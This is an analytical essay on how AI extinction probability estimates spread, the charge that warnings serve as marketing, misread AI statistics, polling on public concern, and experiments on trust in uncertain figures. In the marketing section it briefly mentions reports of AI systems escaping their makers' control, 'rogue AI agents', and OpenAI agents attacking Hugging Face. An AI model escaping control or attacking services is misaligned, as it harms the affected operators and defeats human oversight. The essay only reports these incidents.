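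Critics of the warnings are in a similar position. In *Tech Bros Cry Wolf* (2026), published by the campaign group Pull the Plug, Jones complains that journalists "parrot the round numbers" without asking for evidence, and so give AI companies publicity that would otherwise cost a fortune. The complaint about evidence is reasonable, but Jones also rounds Hubinger's "more than 10%" to "10%", on a page that links to a donation form. Shendruk calls it "a safe bet" that someone benefits when AI insiders talk of extinction, but someone also benefits from a newsletter headed "Stop trusting the extinction math". The benefit doesn't show that the writer is wrong in either case.

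### Fear as a sales pitch

Critics who allege self-interest most often target AI companies. Axios reported that many people saw Hubinger's post as either a public relations blunder or deliberate "fear marketing" by Anthropic, weeks before a stock market listing that could value the company at $2 trillion.

The better version of the charge against the companies accepts that their warnings are sincere and argues that the warnings sell the product anyway. A cruder version says the companies don't believe their own warnings. That would require many people to have kept up the same pretense for years, including when there was no stock to sell.

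Serazio (2026), a communication professor at Boston College, argues in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* that companies seeking some of the highest valuations in history need investors to believe that they own the most powerful technology in history. Nothing sounds more powerful than a technology that could end the human race, and investors would assume that such a technology can also handle routine work like answering customers' emails. On this view, Coxon could be right that the warning was "not a marketing stunt", because a warning can advertise the product even if nobody intended it to.

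Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) also accepts that Coxon and Hubinger mean what they say. It uses the term "criti-hype", which Lee Vinsel of Virginia Tech coined for criticism that feeds on hype and adds to it. It argues that the danger can serve as a reason to build the technology. If dangerous AI is coming anyway, careful people should build it before careless people do, and the larger the risk, the more money the careful people can ask for. Such fears were part of the case for founding OpenAI in 2015 as a competitor to DeepMind.

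A company could produce something much like a marketing campaign without planning one, just by tolerating staff whose sincere warnings happen to help it and discouraging staff whose warnings don't.

Kirsten Korosec, an editor at the technology site TechCrunch, applied the same reasoning to reports of AI systems escaping their makers' control. A weak model wouldn't worry anyone, so each alarming incident also shows what the model can do. An ordinary company would lose value if it announced that its product might be catastrophic, but Korosec thinks AI investors may see danger as a sign that a company is ahead. 凤凰网科技 asked in the title of its Chinese report on the TechCrunch discussion, *AI公司频频警告人类末日，真担忧还是另一种炫技？* (2026), whether the warnings are real worry or another way of showing off.

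In April 2026, Anthropic limited its Claude Mythos model to selected organizations because of the model's hacking abilities. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing. He called the decision "clearly incredible marketing" and compared it to threatening people with a bomb and then offering them "a bomb shelter for $100 million", as quoted in Shopifreaks' *Sam Altman accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing with Claude Mythos* (2026). OpenAI competes with Anthropic for customers, so the accusation also served OpenAI's own marketing.

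Several replies are available, and they answer different versions of the charge.

Many of the people who give high estimates have no AI product to sell. Hinton left Google in 2023, citing his age but also warning about the technology. AI Impacts published its survey answers without names, so respondents couldn't attract investors or fame by giving a high number. More than half still put at least a 5% chance on an extremely bad outcome. This is good evidence against the idea that companies invented the danger, but it doesn't refute Serazio's argument, since a company can profit from someone else's warning.

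Others have made sacrifices to speak out. Anthony Ha, another TechCrunch editor, distinguished Coxon from executives who often talk about risk, because Coxon gave up a job over it. Resigning is better evidence of belief than a post by someone who stays, though it also brought Coxon a very large audience. But people who make the better version of the charge already accept that people like Coxon are sincere.

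Warnings also invite regulation, and this reply does answer the better version of the argument, because it concerns the effects of warnings rather than the motives behind them. Axios reported that Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed a ban on superintelligence and was calling senators to a briefing on AI's "extraordinary dangers". A company would have little reason to advertise in a way that encourages a ban. However, it can encourage alarm in general and still resist the rules that would hurt its business most. Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* criticizes Amodei for wanting transparency rules first and binding ones later, arguing that this is far too slow for the dangers he describes, and says that Anthropic has watered down bills in the past. Altman's complaint about Mythos points to another possible benefit, since he suggested that some people use safety concerns to justify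 keeping AI in fewer hands.

Some of the incidents also make poor advertisements. Sean O'Kane, a third TechCrunch editor, pointed to OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. To him this looked less like a polished demonstration than like a company that didn't fully understand what its models were doing. (O'Kane also joked that Anthropic's lawyers would have to tell investors that the technology might destroy humanity, and that this would be bad for business.)

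Serazio's own research gives another reason for doubt. In more than seventy television commercials for AI, Serazio found themes such as efficiency and empowering entrepreneurs. Some show AI organizing a book club or writing a child's fan letter. In advertising they pay for, companies mostly seem to sell convenience. Fear may still work on investors, but Korosec's view of the market is an impression. Testing it would mean comparing how investors respond to companies that issue warnings with how they respond to similar companies that don't.

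It is therefore plausible that warnings have the effect the charge describes, but the charge is a weak explanation of why people give them. It also doesn't show whether an estimate is too high. Companies that sell smoke alarms profit from the fear of fire, but fire is still a real danger. A reader who doubts a company's figure can look for estimates from people with less at stake, which is easier than guessing the company's motives.

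### The 95% of AI pilots that "failed"

Figures that make AI look weak can spread as well as alarming ones. One of the most widely repeated AI statistics of 2025 was the claim that 95% of companies' trial projects with generative AI, the kind that produces text or images, had failed.

The number comes from *The GenAI Divide* (Challapally, Pease and colleagues, 2025), a report from NANDA, a project at the MIT Media Lab that builds infrastructure for AI agents. According to one chart in the report, 60% of organizations had investigated AI tools made for a specific task, 20% had piloted them, and 5% had successfully implemented them.

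These are all percentages of the whole sample, so the 95% of organizations that had not succeeded with a specialized tool include the 80% that had never tried one. Among those that ran a pilot, the success rate was 5 divided by 20, or 25%. Futuriom's *Why We Don't Believe MIT NANDA's Weird AI Study* (2025) compared the mistake to saying that 95% of drivers failed at driving when 80% of them had no car or had never learned.

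To count as a success, a project also had to have a "marked and sustained" effect on productivity or profit, as reported by users or executives. Projects that broke even or helped a little didn't count. The figure left out general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, which 40% of organizations had implemented, on the grounds that they mainly improve individual productivity.

The confusion began with the report's own summary, which said that 95% of organizations were "getting zero return", which doesn't follow from the chart, and that just 5% of "integrated AI pilots" were extracting millions in value. On August 18, 2025, Fortune published *MIT report* (Estrada, 2025), whose full headline said that 95% of generative AI pilots were failing. The article also described the sample as 150 interviews and a survey of 350 employees, when the report had 52 interviews and 153 survey responses. A day later,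 Virtualization Review's *MIT report finds most AI business investments fail, reveals GenAI divide* (2025) gave the correct sample figures. On August 21, *An MIT report that 95% of AI pilots fail spooked investors* (Kahn, 2025) repeated Fortune's incorrect ones.

| Where | What the figure described | Sample |
|---|---|---|
| Report, chart | 5% of organizations had succeeded with a specialized tool, and 20% had piloted one | 52 interviews, 153 survey responses |
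| Report, summary | 95% of organizations get "zero return" | the same |
| Estrada | 95% of generative AI pilots are failing | 150 interviews, 350 employees |
| Kahn | 95% of pilots brought no discernible savings or profit | 150 interviews, 350 employees |

The true sample size matters because the chart relies on interviews. If all 52 organizations answered, 5% is two or three of them. Three successes out of 52 would be compatible with a true rate from about 1% to 16%. The corrected figure of 25% is even less certain, because only about ten organizations would have run a pilot. Challapally and colleagues acknowledged that their sample might not be representative and that six months might be too short to judge a complicated project, but they put these cautions at the back of the report.

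The researchers also had something to gain. They concluded that AI tools were failing because they couldn't learn or remember, and named NANDA among the frameworks that would help. Kahn raised this possible incentive in Fortune that week, but said there was no sign the team had skewed the results.

Rob Wiblin, who traced the figure for 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that encourages people to work on AI risk, found that Forbes, Axios, The Hill, Harvard Business Review and dozens of others had repeated it. Wiblin thinks it spread because it had MIT's name on it and many people wanted to believe it. He overreaches when he says that nobody could get hold of the report when the Fortune story went viral, since Virtualization Review was telling readers where to find it online the next day. Critics of hype can also be drawn to a good story, and an organization concerned about powerful AI has its own reasons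 to attack a claim that AI doesn't work.

The 95% figure shows that warnings about AI's power aren't the only claims that spread. But investors took it as very bad news, so it doesn't show that good news spreads equally well. Shares in Nvidia, Microsoft and other companies fell that week, though Kahn also mentions Altman's remark about a bubble in AI startups as a supposed cause. The UCL survey's 3% is a better example of a reassuring number that gained a stronger headline as it spread.

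Many estimates fall between the frightening and the dismissive, and give a headline writer little to work with. Harford describes AIRO, a project in which AI forecasters put the chance of AI killing roughly a billion people at less than 0.5% by 2030 and less than 5% by 2050. These estimates specify an event and a date, but they are too low to cause a panic and too high to justify dismissing the danger.

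How far a dramatic percentage spreads also depends on timing. In 2023, the consulting firm Capgemini found that 88% of AI pilots never reached production. That is nearly as bad as 95%, but Kahn notes that earlier surveys of this kind had no effect on the stock market. By August 2025, investors were already worried about a bubble and, in Kahn's view, looking for a reason to sell.

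## Whether the figures change public concern

A figure can reach millions of people without changing what any of them think. Polls are the obvious way to check whether opinions have changed, but pollsters ask about three different things: likelihood (how probable a person thinks an outcome is), worry (how much it troubles them), and priority (whether they want politicians to deal with it ahead of other problems). A person can put the chance of extinction at 1% and still worry about it a great deal, or think it likely but worry little and vote on other issues, such as grocery prices.

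### Likely, but not a top issue

The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) shows that voters can think AI is likely to cause human extinction without treating it as a top issue. The magazine polled 3,008 registered voters between May 29 and June 3, 2026. Of these, 27% said AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% listed AI as one of their two top issues. A quarter of those polled thought extinction was likely and left AI out of their top two.

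That leaves about 2% who thought extinction likely and also put AI in their top two. The other 4% who ranked AI that high did not think extinction likely, so they were presumably worried about something else, such as jobs.

The headline's "don't care" is an overstatement, because voters could name only two issues and anyone whose third concern was AI would be counted as indifferent. (The headline about the UCL survey's 3% was misleading in the same way because it left out the word "top".) But "could end humanity" is too weak, since these voters said extinction was likely.

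Lakshya Jain, who directs political data at The Argument, thinks the danger stays theoretical for voters until they see AI affecting their own lives. He compares it to abortion. Ending Roe v. Wade was unpopular in advance, but until Roe was overturned, polls hardly showed how much it would hurt Republicans in 2022. If he is right, the 6% could rise quickly after a serious accident, whatever researchers estimate at the time.

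The priority people give AI also depends on whether a question makes them choose between issues. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported an AP-NORC poll from October 2026 in which about eight in ten US adults called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About as many said the same of protecting workers, and most also rated limiting environmental harm and growing the economy as highly important. These respondents could call every goal very important, while The Argument's voters had to leave out nearly every issue, so the eight in ten and the 6% can both be accurate.

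Polls in April 2023 showed a similar gap between worry and perceived likelihood. YouGov asked 20,810 US adults how concerned they were that AI might "cause the end of the human race on Earth", and 46% were very or somewhat concerned. Rethink Priorities, a research organization, polled 2,444 US adults, and only 4% named AI as the most likely cause of human extinction. People can worry about several dangers at once, and YouGov found at least four other possible causes of extinction that concerned more Americans than AI did.

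YouGov's wording is also ambiguous, so the 46% can't be converted into a probability. Someone who thinks extinction by AI would be terrible but is almost impossible could honestly answer "very concerned" because of the outcome or "not at all concerned" because of the odds.

### "Moderate" plus "almost certain"

The polling firm Public First surveyed 2,064 US adults online for Politico from September 13 to 15, 2026, beginning five days after Coxon announced his resignation. It asked about the risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity. *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (The Express Tribune, 2026) reports that 17% considered destruction "almost certain", 20% called the risk significant, and 26% called it moderate. Another 22% saw a very small risk or none, according to *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026).

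The three higher categories add up to 63%, and Common Dreams put that total in its headline, *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026). The Express Tribune rounded it up to "about two-thirds". Adding categories is normal practice, but here it groups people who think the end is almost certain with people who see a moderate risk. The word "fear" also presents a judgment of likelihood as an emotion. Landymore's "terrified" goes further, and "now" implies that most Americans weren't terrified before, which a single poll can't show.

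Only 37% chose "significant" or "almost certain", so an editor who drew the line one category higher could have written the opposite headline, "63% of Americans don't see a significant risk from AI". That would be about as accurate as the headline that ran, though some of that 63% may have been undecided. Both headlines count the 26% who chose "moderate". Nobody knows what probability those people had in mind, and one could have meant 5% while another meant 40%.

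Coverage of an earlier poll also made its answers sound firmer. Yahoo/YouGov (2025) surveyed 1,770 US adults from October 23 to 27, 2025. Android Central reported in its headline that most Americans think AI will destroy humanity one day, but in the article it hedged this with "maybe even."

These polls, and two more published later in September, are hard to read as a trend because they ask about different outcomes. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, published on September 18, reported that most Americans worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people, which is a much broader event than extinction. On September 30, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 73% were very (38%) or somewhat (35%) concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival.

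Quinnipiac's 73% doesn't show that concern had risen in the two weeks since Politico's 63%, because the polls asked different questions. Politico asked respondents to judge the size of a risk, while Quinnipiac asked how concerned they were about something that "could potentially" be a threat, which is easier to agree with. Quinnipiac's respondents were also thinking about people misusing AI. When they had to choose, 52% were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about AI agents doing so on their own.

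### Questions asked more than once

To measure change, pollsters have to ask similar samples the same question at different times. Our World in Data notes that most surveys of AI opinion are snapshots and that comparable long-run data are rare. Several pollsters have repeated a question, though. Pew Research Center (2026) asks whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more excited or more concerned. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a panel's answers from two interviews that year about AI's effect on the country over the next ten years.

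| Question | Pollster | Results in order |
|---|---|---|
| Very or somewhat concerned that AI will end the human race | YouGov | 46% (April 2023), 43% (November 2023), 36% (late 2024) |
| AI will do more harm than good in my daily life | Quinnipiac | 44% (April 2025), 55% (March 2026), 53% (September 2026) |
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | Pew | 50% (June 2025), 52% (June 2026) |
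| AI's impact on the US will be negative | Annenberg | 42% (February–March 2026), 39% (June–July 2026) |

Only the first question is about extinction. YouGov (2023) put it to 1,989 adults in November 2023, and MarketingProfs reported the result from 1,110 adults in late 2024. Concern fell by ten points over the period in which "p(doom)" went from forum shorthand to a term in national newspapers. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that concern simply rises as the figures spread. It doesn't prove that the warnings had no effect, since concern might have fallen further without them. YouGov found that concern rose again between March and June 2025.

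In the late 2024 survey, concern was higher, at 49%, among people who said they knew a great deal about AI. They may have become worried after reading more warnings, or they may already have been worried and read more as a result.

Quinnipiac's question about harm and good is the only one in the table with results from both before and after the September warnings. Its earlier poll, also called *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), surveyed 1,397 adults in March with a margin of error of 3.3 percentage points, so the fall from 55% to 53% in the share expecting more harm than good could easily be chance. The large increase in that share came between April 2025 and March 2026. Over those eleven months, the share with no opinion fell by seven points and the share expecting more good than harm fell by four. The increase therefore probably came more from undecided people forming an opinion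 than from optimists changing their minds, although these totals show only net movement.

The flat result since March is weak evidence about worry over extinction, because the question is about people's day-to-day lives. A person who became convinced in September that AI might kill everyone within ten years could still expect it to be useful until then. The reports on the Politico and Quinnipiac polls don't compare any extinction question with an earlier result, so they can't show whether the September warnings made people more worried about extinction.

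Pew's two-point change could also be due to chance. Gallup found that Americans' attitudes toward AI worsened in 2026 after improving for two years, and that they shifted most among young adults.

Annenberg's panel has an advantage over the other polls because 1,241 of its members answered both times, so a change in their answers can't be due to sampling different people. Their view of AI's impact on the country didn't change significantly in four months, but opposition to new data centers in their own area rose from 49% to 61%. Opinion about AI can evidently change quickly, and in this case it changed on something people might see near their homes, as Jain's argument would predict.

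### Three experiments with headlines

Unlike polls, a randomized experiment can separate the effect of a warning from the effects of other events that month. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three such experiments. They tested the common complaint that extinction warnings draw attention away from harms AI already causes, such as bias and misinformation.

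The researchers recruited 10,800 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The first experiment, in February 2024, had 3,000 Americans. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. Nobody took part twice. Participants read five headlines with their opening lines. Depending on the group, all five were about AI as a catastrophic risk, its present harms or its benefits. A control group read none. To keep the style constant, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines to read like the New York Times.

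Participants then rated statements about AI. Depending on the experiment, they judged whether AI was capable of causing an outcome, how likely the outcome was within ten years, and how significant it would be.

The catastrophe headlines raised the rating of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. Either rise is equivalent to about one reader in four moving up a point. The third experiment also used a ten-point scale, on which the rise was 0.31 and did not remain significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests. They had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with that many tests at the usual 5% threshold, three or four would look significant by chance even if the headlines had no effect.

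Hoes and Gilardi conclude that there is no consistent evidence that catastrophe headlines distract people from present harms, and their results support this. The second experiment came closest to showing distraction. People who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the difference just missed significance after the correction, and it disappeared in the larger third experiment. In the first experiment, the catastrophe headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause present harms. Participants in the third experiment also rated present harms as more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

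The evidence that the headlines made people worry is weaker. The abstract describes the effect as an increase in "concerns", but the significant results are for capability, and a person can think AI capable of something without being troubled by it. The capability question was how likely AI was to "cause or be capable of causing" a harm, and Hoes and Gilardi later suspected that it mixed different judgments. The experiments also measured reactions to five headlines read in a survey, so they can't show how long the effect lasts.

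Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who advocate AI regulation, argue from similar evidence that extinction messages have failed to mobilize people for long. They suggest this is because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and don't see how the story involves them. They say messages about jobs, relationships and mental health are better at raising concern. Their argument is compatible with the headline experiments, since a message can change what people think AI could do without giving them a reason to act.

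### An evening at Harvard

The reported effect was larger after a much longer warning. On March 11, 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gave a public talk at Harvard. He spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions for another 13. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reported that the audience's median estimate rose from 50% to 70%.

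The question was adapted from one of AI Impacts' questions about extinction or severe disempowerment, with the added assumption that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded". People chose one of seven ranges instead of writing a number. The median answer was in the 40–60% range before the event and in the 60–80% range after it. The 50% and 70% figures are the midpoints of those ranges, so nobody answered "70%". A headline saying that a Harvard audience put the risk of extinction at 70% would also leave out severe disempowerment and the assumption about AI companies.

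Of the 89 people who completed both surveys, most (54) chose the same range twice, while 29 moved up and 6 moved down. The mean, also calculated from midpoints, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose by 20 points, about three times as much, because one changed answer near the middle of the group can move it by a whole range.

People new to the subject changed their estimates most. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about it, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them, with an average rise of 12 points. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates, and two lowered them. Ten people are too few to show a pattern, but *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, also found that short readings about the risk did not significantly change respondents' beliefs.

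The audience was unusually worried about AI even before the talk. These people had chosen to spend an evening on a book whose title predicts everyone's death, and their median estimate was already ten times the 5% that AI researchers had given AI Impacts. Beforehand, 93% of them agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of 1,001 US voters in a 2023 poll and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey. That left little room for an increase, and the share rose to 96% after the talk. About half of the roughly 180 attendees are missing from the comparison because they skipped one or both surveys.

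Kestin and Soares also had no control group, such as people who answered twice with an unrelated lecture in between. Some of the change could come from answering the same question again, or from feeling that the speaker hoped for a higher number. They acknowledge this social pressure and note that anonymous answers reduce it without removing it. They were also measuring the effect of their own event. An hour of argument probably persuaded some of the newcomers, but the size of the effect is uncertain, and the result is weak evidence of how a percentage affects someone who sees it while scrolling.

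### 1% against 10%

Searches turned up no experiment that varied the stated probability. Hoes and Gilardi varied the subject of the headlines, and everyone in the Harvard audience heard the same talk. So it is unknown whether "a 10% chance of extinction" worries people more than "a 1% chance", or whether adding "within a hundred years" calms them.

Such an experiment would be fairly simple. Researchers could show four groups the same short news story with a 1% chance of extinction, a 10% chance, a 10% chance within a hundred years, or no number. They would ask separately how likely extinction seems, how much it worries people and where AI ranks among political issues, then ask again a month later. Reliably detecting a rise in the share of worried people from 40% to 45% takes about 1,500 people per group, or 6,000 in all, fewer than Hoes and Gilardi recruited.

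If people reacted the same way to 1% and 10%, rounding an estimate would have little effect on public worry, and the mere mention of extinction would matter more than the figure. If including the time horizon changed their reaction, an editor who cut "within a hundred years" to save space would change how frightened readers are as well as what they know.

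## How the figures bear on public trust

Being frightened by a figure, or believing it, is different from trusting the person who gave it. People who worry that AI warnings damage "trust" could mean trust in the figure, in the person who gave it, in AI scientists as a group, or in the companies that build AI.

A single warning can raise one kind of trust and lower another. A reader who sees Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% may consider it a guess but respect him for being open about his employer's technology. The same reader may trust Anthropic less for building something its own staff consider that dangerous. Another reader might trust the company more for letting employees talk this way, or suspect Hubinger of marketing.

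People should trust a rough guess less than a measurement, so when they lose trust in a number, it may only mean they have understood that it is a guess. It is worse if they stop trusting someone who was honest about guessing.

The kind of trust that changes also matters, because different kinds relate differently to support for regulation. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) used a representative US survey from 2023 to compare people's trust with their views on slowing or banning advanced AI. People who trusted the government more were more likely to support such rules, while people who trusted AI companies or the technology more were less likely to. If these correlations are causal, a warning that made people distrust both companies and government would have opposing effects on support for regulation.

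### AI companies and AI scientists

In September 2026, a Quinnipiac University poll asked Americans how much they trusted the leaders of AI companies. It found that 24% had a lot of trust (3%) or some (21%), while 74% had little (29%) or none (45%). The question was about leaders, so it doesn't measure trust in the companies' researchers or products.

The best comparison of public views of researchers comes from *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* (Walter, Ophir and colleagues, 2025). Members of a national US panel rated AI scientists, scientists in general and climate scientists on the same 13 items, from 1 to 5. The table shows four of the items, and higher scores are more favorable.

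| Item | AI scientists (2025) | Scientists in general (2025) | Climate scientists (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competent | 3.65 | 3.91 | 3.83 |
| Trustworthy | 2.97 | 3.56 | 3.62 |
| Share my values | 2.67 | 3.19 | 3.31 |
| Avoid unintended consequences | 2.33 | 2.85 | 2.99 |

Respondents rated AI scientists as nearly as competent as other scientists, but much less trustworthy. Walter and colleagues emphasize unintended consequences, the item on which AI scientists scored lowest. But the gap with scientists in general was slightly larger for trustworthiness (0.59 points) than for unintended consequences (0.52). The trustworthiness gap may be the bigger problem for anyone publishing a risk estimate, because readers of an extinction estimate have to rely heavily on the honesty of the person who gives it.

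A 2024 Annenberg survey asked how much people trusted scientists to act in the best interest of "people like you". According to an excerpt in Slashdot's *Survey Finds Public Perception of Scientists' Credibility Has Slipped*, 12% had a great deal or a lot of trust in AI scientists, compared with 36% for scientists in general and 41% for medical scientists.

Comparing this 12% with Quinnipiac's 24% doesn't show that Americans trust AI executives twice as much as AI scientists, because the 24% includes people with only "some" trust. Just 3% had a lot. The surveys were also more than two years apart, and it isn't clear whether people who hear "AI scientist" picture, for example, a professor or an employee of OpenAI.

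The Annenberg Public Policy Center didn't ask about trust in its two 2026 surveys, but the results show that Americans don't reject AI in every area. In February and March, 57% expected it to have a positive effect on medical research. In June and July, only 6% expected a positive effect on privacy, and 69% expected a negative one. The share who said the government had done too little to regulate AI was 65% in the first survey and 68% in the second, a difference that could be due to chance. Wanting more regulation isn't the same as distrust, since most people who trust their doctor still want doctors to need a license.

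### Low trust after a wave of warnings

Quinnipiac introduced its September results as following "recent warnings about rogue AI agents". A single poll can't show that trust fell, let alone why, though a reader could easily take the 74% as a result of those warnings.

AI scientists also had low ratings before the September warnings. Their average score for trustworthiness was 2.99 in February 2024 and 2.97 in February 2025, and Walter and colleagues found no significant change in the scientists' overall rating between those dates. Earlier warnings could have contributed to the low ratings, but so could concerns about job losses, privacy or the companies' behavior.

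Distrust could also cause alarm about AI. A person who already distrusts AI companies, perhaps because of how they handle personal data, may find it easier to believe that the companies are building something deadly. A poll would then show alarm and distrust together even if no warning had changed anyone's trust.

Public trust in scientists can also rise while they are issuing warnings. *An anchor in troubled times*, a study of German surveys, reports a huge increase in trust in science when the COVID-19 pandemic broke out, followed by a smaller decrease between April and November 2020. Surveys in the Netherlands, Switzerland, Britain and the United States also found increases. AI may be different, because many of the people who warn about it also help to build it.

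### Adding a range or a sentence

Experiments can isolate the effect of how a figure is worded, which polls can't do. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports four online experiments with 4,249 people and a fifth with 1,531 readers of the BBC News website.

In the first experiment, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment in Britain, tigers in India or global warming. Some saw only a number, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people. Others also saw a range, such as 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, or a statement that there was some uncertainty and the number "could be somewhat higher or lower". All of them then rated their trust from 1 to 7.

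| What people saw | Trust in the number | Trust in the writers of the report |
|---|---|---|
| Number only | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| Number and range | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| Number and sentence about uncertainty | 3.51 | 4.19 |

The differences between the first two rows could be due to chance, but the sentence lowered trust in the number by a full point and also lowered trust in the writers. When the researchers combined all four online experiments, a range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations and had no detectable effect on trust in the source. The sentence lowered trust in the number by 0.55 standard deviations and trust in the source by 0.21.

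One plausible reason is that readers can't tell from the sentence whether the number might be wrong by a thousand or a million. Hinton's "wild guess" remark has the same drawback, since people learn from it that the number is uncertain but not how uncertain.

In the third experiment, 1,200 participants read a news-style text about a fall in unemployment of 116,000. Adding "range between 17,000 and 215,000" didn't significantly lower trust in the number. Giving only the range lowered trust in the numbers by about half a point, but didn't lower trust in the civil servants responsible for them. This result is awkward for AI estimates, because Hinton's 10% to 20% and Amodei's 10% to 25% are also ranges without a best guess.

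Readers on the BBC website saw the unemployment rate given as 3.9%, as "an estimated 3.9%", or as an estimated 3.9% with a range of 3.7% to 4.1%. The range made the rate seem less certain, but readers trusted the number and the statisticians about as much as they did without it. Trust may have held up because the range was narrow.

Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, repeated the test with wider ranges and a deadlier subject. Early in the pandemic, they told 10,519 people in 12 countries that about 17% of those aged 70 to 80 who caught COVID-19 needed hospital care. Adding a range of 10% to 34% lowered trust in the number by 0.15 points out of seven and had no significant effect on trust in the source. A sentence about uncertainty lowered trust in the number by 0.26 points and trust in the source by 0.12.

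The second study is more comparable to AI risk estimates because it included a forecast of deaths. Some of its 2,309 British participants read that about 591 people a day would die in the coming week, with or without a range of 371 to 1,081. Others read about deaths in the past week. Adding a range didn't significantly change trust in the number or its source, and participants trusted the forecasts about as much as the figures for the past week.

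AI Impacts concluded in *Paper Summary*, its post about the 2020 study, that "Numerically expressing uncertainty when talking to the public is fine." That is a fair summary for official statistics, but the study didn't test forecasts, let alone forecasts of extinction.

People's existing beliefs may also affect how they react to stated uncertainty. In the fourth experiment by van der Bles and colleagues, people with positive and negative attitudes to immigration reacted similarly to uncertainty about migration figures. By contrast, Dries, McDowell and colleagues (2025), in *The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency*, started from the hypothesis that stating uncertainty reduces trust more when the evidence fits what people already believe. If so, a hedged warning about AI would reduce trust more among people who already fear AI than among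 skeptics.

### The confident figure, before and after it fails

A common argument for giving one firm number is that people trust experts who sound sure. Gaertig and Simmons (2023), in *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice*, tested a similar claim in 12 studies with 17,615 people, who earned bonuses for accurate predictions. In some of the studies, participants predicted the total points in a football game, then saw a statistical model's prediction and chose which of the two to submit. Some read only that the model predicted 45 points. Others also read that there was a 75% chance of a total between 30 and 60.

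In 11 of the 12 studies, people followed advice more when it included a range, although the difference was not always statistically significant. Following advice isn't quite the same as trusting the adviser, because a range can also persuade people by showing them that their own guess falls outside it.

The strongest evidence in favor of sounding certain comes from the COVID-19 pandemic. Kreps and Kriner (2020) ran five survey experiments with more than 6,000 Americans in May and June 2020. According to Cornell University's press release, *Sensational COVID-19 communication erodes confidence in science* (2020), messages that stressed the most alarming projections raised support for using COVID-19 models to guide policy by 21%, mostly among people who knew less about science. Emphasizing uncertainty eroded trust in some contexts. Kerr and colleagues describe one such result, in which people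 who saw a forecast of deaths as a range expressed less trust in scientists than people who saw a single number.

That result seems to contradict Kerr and colleagues' own experiments, but it concerned scientists in general, while their experiments asked about the people who produced the number. A range might therefore reduce trust in scientists as a group without making the person who gives it less credible.

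The headline of the Cornell release reflects a prediction about what happens when alarming projections later turn out to be wrong, not the 21% increase reported in its text. Kriner explained in Dolan (2020), *Democratic criticism of COVID-19 models — but not Republican criticism — erodes public trust*, that catastrophic messages can rally support in the short term but may do harm once new data challenge them. The experiments found that reversals in projections could reduce trust in science. But according to Medical News Today's *Difficulties in communicating COVID-19 science made clear in new study*, the third experiment tested reversals, and the fourth and fifth tested catastrophic messages. The long-term harm of catastrophic messages is therefore a reasonable inference from separate experiments.

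(Dolan also reported that Kreps wanted scientists to "sidestep uncertainty altogether". In the Cornell release, Kreps recommends acknowledging it.)

In November 2020, Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues asked 328 people in Britain to imagine a government representative announcing a COVID-19 vaccine (*Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic*, 2022). Half read that the vaccine was 60% effective, and half that it was between 50% and 70% effective. All of them then read that the most reliable research put its effectiveness nearer to 40%.

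Both groups trusted the representative equally at first, although the researchers had expected the range to earn less trust. After the bad news, trust fell in both groups, but it fell further among people who had heard the single figure, ending 0.34 standard deviations below the level among people who had heard the range. The range limited the loss of trust somewhat, even though it was also wrong, since 40% lies outside it.

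The range may not account for all of that advantage, because the two announcements also differed in other ways. The confident one said the vaccine "will significantly drive down the infection rate", while the cautious one said it "will hopefully" do so and explained that the data didn't allow a more precise estimate. The advantage may have come from that explanation or from the weaker promise.

McMahon, Naylor and colleagues, in *Anchors aweigh?*, found a similar pattern for inflation. They showed 1,600 people in Britain a central bank's forecast as either a single line or a fan chart, which has shaded bands for the likely outcomes. At first, the single line pulled people's expectations slightly closer to the forecast. When inflation then differed from the forecast, expectations moved away from the bank's forecasts, but less among people who had seen the fan chart. The experiment measured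 people's inflation expectations, which are only indirect evidence of whether they trusted the bank.

In a separate survey of 300 members of the public, half thought a single-line forecast showed little uncertainty, when it gave no information about uncertainty. Some readers may likewise take a bare "10%" as more exact than the speaker intended.

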